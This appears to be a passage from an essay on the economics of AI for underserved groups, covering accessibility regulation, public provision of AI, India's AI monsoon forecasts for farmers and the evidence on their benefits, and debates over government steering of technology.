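In many places, organizations comply with accessibility rules only on paper. Baskerville and colleagues studied Britain, the United States, India and Kenya, and found uneven enforcement of disability and accessibility laws in all four. Weak enforcement also creates a market for products that only appear to provide accessibility. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission required accessiBe, which sells an automated tool for websites, to pay $1 million over claims that its AI could make any site meet the accessibility standard. Testing by disabled people would catch many such failures, but requiring it makes a rule more expensive.

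A rule can also lead an organisation to withdraw a product. The University of California, Berkeley, used to offer more than 20,000 lecture recordings free to the public. In 2016 the Justice Department found that much of the university's online material was inaccessible to deaf and blind people, and in 2017 Berkeley removed the recordings from public access. The removal took the lectures away from hearing and sighted people without, at first, benefiting deaf and blind people. In 2022 the university agreed to make its online content accessible. Automatic captions have since made such work much cheaper, so a rule that was once too expensive to follow may become reasonable as technology improves.

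Some rules may harm the people they are meant to protect. In 2001 Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Angrist found that employment of disabled Americans fell after the Americans with Disabilities Act banned discrimination at work and required employers to accommodate disabled staff. They suggested that employers had avoided hiring people who might be expensive to accommodate or dismiss. Other economists dispute the finding, partly because it depends on how surveys define disability. A company that has to serve disabled customers could similarly avoid places where many of them live, unless the rule covers the whole market.

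New companies are especially vulnerable to fixed costs. In the example of the phone maker, a rule that costs $60 million adds $6 per customer for a company with 10 million customers and $60 for one with a million. The smaller company might never enter the market, leaving everyone with less choice. Exempting small companies avoids this but leaves some products inaccessible.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let a manufacturer sell up to 90,000 self-driving vehicles a year that don't meet federal standards written for human drivers, up from the current limit of 2,500. The bill would also restrict states' power to set their own performance standards for these vehicles, which could make it harder for a state to require an accessible design.

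Congress could instead make wheelchair access a condition of the higher limit. Every large company would then face the same cost, and none could avoid it by moving to another city. An immediate requirement might delay services that blind people already use, because nobody has yet put a proven automatic wheelchair restraint into a robotaxi. A requirement that began only when a company reached a certain size would reduce that risk. Based on the invented figures used earlier, the right threshold would be a little over three times Waymo's present size.

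## Public provision, and whether governments choose better than markets

Purchasing and accessibility rules leave private companies to develop the product. A government can also provide a public option, which is a product or service that a public body supplies alongside private ones, or supply some of what developers need to make their own. For AI, the public body might own a model or the computers that run it, run a service on models that others built, or pay for data and tools that any developer can use.

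| What the public supplies | Example | Cause of neglect it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model or computing | Apertus, an open language model from Swiss public institutions | Reliance on a company that may withdraw or change its model | Adapting the model to each group |
| A service | Weather forecasts by text message | Users who can't pay, and benefits to people who don't buy | Running costs every year |
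| Data and tools | The University of Illinois's recordings of impaired speech | Fixed costs that no single developer could recover | Making and supporting a product |

Public ownership of a model does the least for small groups, because developers can already build on private models cheaply. If a public agency could develop the speech aid B on an existing model for $15 million, it could give the aid away at a cost of $300 per user. Users would gain $150 million, so the project would be worthwhile even if the agency were very inefficient. But if welfare is measured by what users can pay, the gain is only $20 million, and the agency would waste money if it overspent by more than a third.

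Companies sometimes provide shared tools without public money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, contrast two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, kept their obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations. Volvo let every carmaker use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit from advanced technology, though they leave open which institutions should deliver the benefit. Volvo could afford to forgo royalties because it made its money from cars, whereas a company whose only product is an aid for a small group has no other income.

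### Why companies didn't sell monsoon forecasts

Much of India's farming depends on one rainy season of about four months. A farmer who plants after the first showers may lose the crop if a long dry spell follows, while one who waits too long has a shorter growing season. India's weather office forecast when the monsoon would reach Kerala, in the far south, but that date is a poor predictor of when the rains will start elsewhere. For other places, it forecast the monsoon's progress only one to three days ahead, according to *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026).

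Kremer (2024), in *Economics and Innovation*, argues that companies undersupply such forecasts partly because farmers who don't subscribe can learn the forecast from those who do. He also notes that the government is the most plausible buyer for new ways of delivering government services, such as digital farming advice, and that a sole buyer can push down the price once the work is done.

But companies do supply some forecasts. *What drives television weather coverage?* points out that television stations broadcast a lot of weather information even though viewers can pass it on for free. *Participatory AI* (2025) describes a start-up that sells farmers very local predictions based on weather stations in their own fields. Some of its customers use the predictions to decide where to send rented combine harvesters, so they probably have more to spend than most Indian smallholders.

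Farmers may also share forecasts less than the theory assumes. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that farmers in a trial in Telangana, India, passed the forecast on within their villages. The farmers were willing to pay about as much for it as for crop insurance. Two other obstacles to selling forecasts may therefore matter as much as sharing. Collecting small payments from millions of people is expensive, and because the monsoon starts only once a year, a farmer would need many seasons to learn whether a seller's forecasts were any good.

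### Who built the forecasts

Poorer countries had fallen behind in forecasting because conventional weather models need supercomputers. In some cases, one-day forecasts in low-income countries were worse than seven-day forecasts in rich ones (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026, *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*). AI models need far less computing power, and some can run on a desktop computer once trained.

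The Indian service combined public and private work. The University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change* describes how a team led from the university tested seven models and chose two: Google's NeuralGCM and AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which is supported by 35 countries. India's weather office provided more than a century of rainfall records. AIM for Scale, an initiative funded by the Gates Foundation and the United Arab Emirates, paid part of the cost, and India's agriculture ministry sent out the forecasts.

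The two AI models weren't good enough by themselves. A farmer in late June already knows whether the rains have started, so a forecast is useful only if it improves on that knowledge. Aitken and colleagues therefore built a statistical model of what a well-informed farmer would expect. It takes the historical dates on which the rains began and drops those that have already passed:

chance of onset next week = share of years with onset in that week ÷ share of years with onset still to come

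In one region, the rains begin in the week after 26 June in 9 percent of years. If they haven't started by 26 June, the chance of them starting in the following week is 42 percent. Beyond the first week or two, the AI models did not reliably beat this simple calculation.

The team combined the statistical model with the AI models, giving the AI models more weight for the coming week and history more weight for later weeks. In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, the combined forecast's error one week ahead was about 15 percent lower than the statistical model's. The advantage shrank for forecasts further ahead but lasted out to four weeks.

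The messages gave probabilities because farmers differ in how much risk they can take. A farmer with a second income may accept a 30 percent chance that a dry spell will follow the first rains, but that risk may be far too high for someone who would go hungry if the crop failed.

### How many farmers the messages reached

The ministry had tried a simpler version in 2024. It sent forecasts to 9.45 million farmers, but only 850,000 of them got a forecast of when the rains would start, according to *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* by Precision Development, a non-profit that helped to write the messages.

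In 2025 the ministry texted the AI forecast to about 38.8 million farmers in 13 states, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. The monsoon reached southern India early that year and then stalled for almost three weeks. The forecast predicted the pause, and farmers had received no other forecast of it, according to Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025).

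The 38.8 million figure counts farmers the ministry texted, and some of them won't have read the message. In telephone surveys in two states, 31 to 52 percent of farmers said they had adjusted their planting decisions. The surveys had no comparison group, and many farmers would have changed their plans in such an odd year anyway.

### What trials found about the benefits

The best evidence on benefits comes from Burlig and colleagues' trial, which tested an earlier, statistical forecast rather than the AI one. They randomly assigned 250 villages to receive a forecast about 40 days before the rains, an offer of insurance, or neither. Farmers whose forecast predicted an earlier monsoon than they expected, and so a longer season, planted 21 percent more land than similar farmers without the forecast. Those whose forecast predicted a later monsoon than they expected planted 22 percent less.

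The effect on profits was less clear. Floods in July destroyed crops, and farmers who had received good news earned no more than the comparison group. Those the floods missed earned an estimated $498 more. Farmers who got bad news saw profits fall by about $400 overall, although that estimate is imprecise. Across all farmers who received forecasts, food spending per person rose by 7 percent. An index of consumption, assets and savings rose by 0.06 standard deviations, a small gain. Other studies using similar indices found gains of 0.02 for emergency loans and 0.11 for irrigation.

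Aitken and colleagues argue that one season's profits are a poor measure of a forecast, because a cautious farmer may sensibly give up some expected profit to avoid ruin. They would instead test whether farmers change their decisions in response to the forecast. Their argument assumes that farmers understand the forecast, but a farmer who misreads it also changes decisions. Arun Shanker, an Indian crop scientist quoted in *India's AI monsoon predictions 'inspire investment'* (2025), warns that a mistaken early forecast can kill seedlings and force farmers to pay for a second sowing.

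Precision Development's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomised trial of the 2025 forecasts in the state of Odisha, in which farmers in 57 areas got voice calls as well as texts and those in 61 areas got only texts. This comparison can show what the calls add, but it can't measure the value of the forecast itself. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect support for the value of forecasts, from a trial of digital farming advice with 13,675 rice farmers in eastern India. Yields rose modestly and farmers were much less likely to lose crops, mainly in places hit by certain kinds of bad weather.

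Kremer estimated in 2024 that better monsoon forecasts could bring Indian farmers more than $3 billion over five years, perhaps 100 times the cost. Shared among 38.8 million farmers, that is about $15 each per year, at a cost of about 15 cents each. The ratio is so high mainly because sending forecasts by text is cheap. If the true benefit were a tenth as large, it would still be 10 times the cost. Kremer helps to lead the group that produced the forecasts. His later estimate of more than $100 in benefits per dollar counts only the government's spending, so it appears to leave out what Google and the European centre spent on their models.

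### Programmes now under way

India's weather office and two other public institutes have since built their own forecasting system, which combines conventional models with AI and covers more than 3,000 sub-districts in 16 states, according to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*. Telangana sends the forecasts by WhatsApp as text, pictures and voice notes. A minister put the system's error at about four days, Outlook Business reports. Delivery is probably still uneven. *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, July 2026) lists weak local advice among the problems facing smallholders in that year's late monsoon.

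The Agency Fund, which supports non-profits, has run an accelerator with OpenAI and the Center for Global Development since January 2025. Each organisation in it was to receive at least $500,000 and OpenAI credits, according to the Center's *A New Accelerator to Design and Study AI Applications in Global Development*. The Agency Fund's *Agency Fund Accelerator* reports the first year's results for eight organisations. Jacaranda Health, which answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, cut its speech recogniser's word error rate in Swahili from 89 to 15 percent. In South Africa, an AI survey got fewer replies from mothers than a fixed list of questions sent by text message.

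The accelerator's results were well short of its plans. Youth Impact, which tutors children by phone, was supposed to reach 700,000 children in the Indian state of Karnataka by 2025. By the first-year report, its AI tool had reached a little over 75,000, and the organisation was planning for more than a million.

None of these figures shows that children learned more or that mothers were healthier, and an AI tool can leave some of its users worse off. In a trial in Kenya that CGD mentions, an AI business coach raised the profits or revenue of already successful entrepreneurs by 15 percent, while struggling ones who used it did 10 percent worse.

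Other programmes have mostly announced intentions. In July 2026 the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the Agency Fund and Endless Network launched a project to share data, designs, tests and purchasing advice for health AI in poorer countries. The initiative's *AI Commons for Global Health* (2026) reports four active working groups but gives no budget. The need seems real, since the Agency Fund found that its organisations were each collecting expensive speech data and had little incentive to share it. Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies, began in February 2025 with $400 million in pledges and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years for public-interest AI.

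### The case against steering

Choosing which AI services to fund means steering technology, and Economic Innovation Group's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* argues that governments shouldn't try. It first objects that nobody can foresee what a technology will be good for. In 1964, a few years after Theodore Maiman built the first laser, he called it "a solution seeking a problem." Lasers now carry telephone calls, read barcodes and cut metal. The gene-editing tool CRISPR grew out of curiosity about repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. An official ranking such research by its likely benefits would probably have ranked it low.

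Rules based on too little knowledge can also prevent better uses. The article mainly argues against the proposal to discourage "so-so" automation, which replaces workers without raising productivity much. To identify it, officials would have to predict how businesses will use a tool, how much it will raise output, whether other industries will then hire more people, and what later inventions will build on it. Mechanical telephone switches put many American operators out of work, and those who found new jobs often earned less. But young women who entered the labour market afterwards found other work, and the switches led to today's digital networks. Economic Innovation Group concludes that governments should help displaced workers instead of blocking the technology.

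Even officials who could tell good uses from bad ones might not act on that knowledge. A few large AI companies know far more about the technology than their regulators do. When a rule's goal is vague, those companies can shape the rule to keep out smaller rivals.

Past attempts at government direction give these worries some support. Acemoglu cites reviews of many failed attempts to pick winning industries, and a study finding that recent Chinese industrial policy did not make companies more productive. Pressure from above on Chinese academics also distorted what they studied. In the United States, traditional Defense Department research contracts have become less effective over time, while contracts that leave researchers freer to propose ideas have produced more successful inventions. But Acemoglu also cites evidence that support for heavy and chemical industries raised productivity in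 South Korea and Finland. The failures are a better argument against officials choosing particular technologies than against all public support.

### What the replies establish

Acemoglu replies that correcting a measurable bias doesn't require picking winners. If prevention earns developers too little, the government can pay more for every year of health that prevention adds and let companies decide how to earn the money. This answers the objection about foresight, but it depends on reliable measurements. His estimates for health care vary widely, and companies would have a reason to relabel other products as preventive, as some did with orphan drugs.

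Uncertainty can also be an argument for some public funding. Acemoglu's earlier work found that markets often put too much into one of two competing technologies, which leaves the economy exposed if that one runs into trouble. If nobody knows which approach will matter, it makes sense to keep developing several, and a government can pay for the unfashionable ones.

Another reply is that governments already steer innovation. Economic Innovation Group concedes that they do so through research grants, but argues that grants are different because the officials who award them don't ask how an invention will affect jobs. That distinction doesn't cover purchasing. Kremer notes that governments account for half of American cement use, so their choice to count or ignore carbon emissions when they buy cement affects which kinds companies develop.

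Public funders can reduce their mistakes by testing projects before they expand them. Kremer helped to start Development Innovation Ventures, an American public fund. He reports that among the innovations it backed, 63 percent of those already tested in a randomised trial reached more than a million people, compared with 12 percent of the rest. The tested projects may have been stronger to begin with, and these figures don't measure how much the projects helped the people they reached.

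### Known needs and unknown suppliers

With aids for disabled people and transport for older people, the reply about government purchasing is stronger than the reply about measurable gaps. Nobody has good estimates of markups across assistive products, or of how much relatives and carers gain from them, so a government wouldn't know how large a correction to make. But governments already decide which wheelchairs and hearing aids to pay for, and those decisions influence what companies can sell, as Medicare's did with the iBOT.

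The laser example also applies less well here. Maiman had a technology and no use for it, whereas a town knows that some residents can't get to the clinic but doesn't know who could take them most cheaply. It can therefore specify the trip without choosing the method or predicting when self-driving cars will be ready. In the earlier invented figures, a small-town ride cost $56 with a human driver and $31 in a robotaxi with no attendant. If the town offers any operator $60 per completed trip, limits waiting times and requires operators to carry wheelchairs, human drivers can start at once. A robotaxi company can take over later if it meets the same conditions, and the town can then lower the price.

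The same reasoning counts against a town running its own robotaxis, or a health service writing its own speech aid, when several suppliers could compete to do it. The case for direct public provision is stronger for shared inputs, such as the recordings of impaired speech, and for services that cost almost nothing to extend to another person, such as the monsoon texts but not robotaxi rides.

Officials can still misjudge what people want, even when the need is obvious, as the low uptake of Britain's free hearing aids suggests. Governments would discover such mistakes sooner if they let users choose between suppliers and paid only for products that people keep using. Companies could still capture the process, because somebody has to decide which products qualify, and the five companies that dominate the hearing aid market would have a strong incentive to influence that decision.
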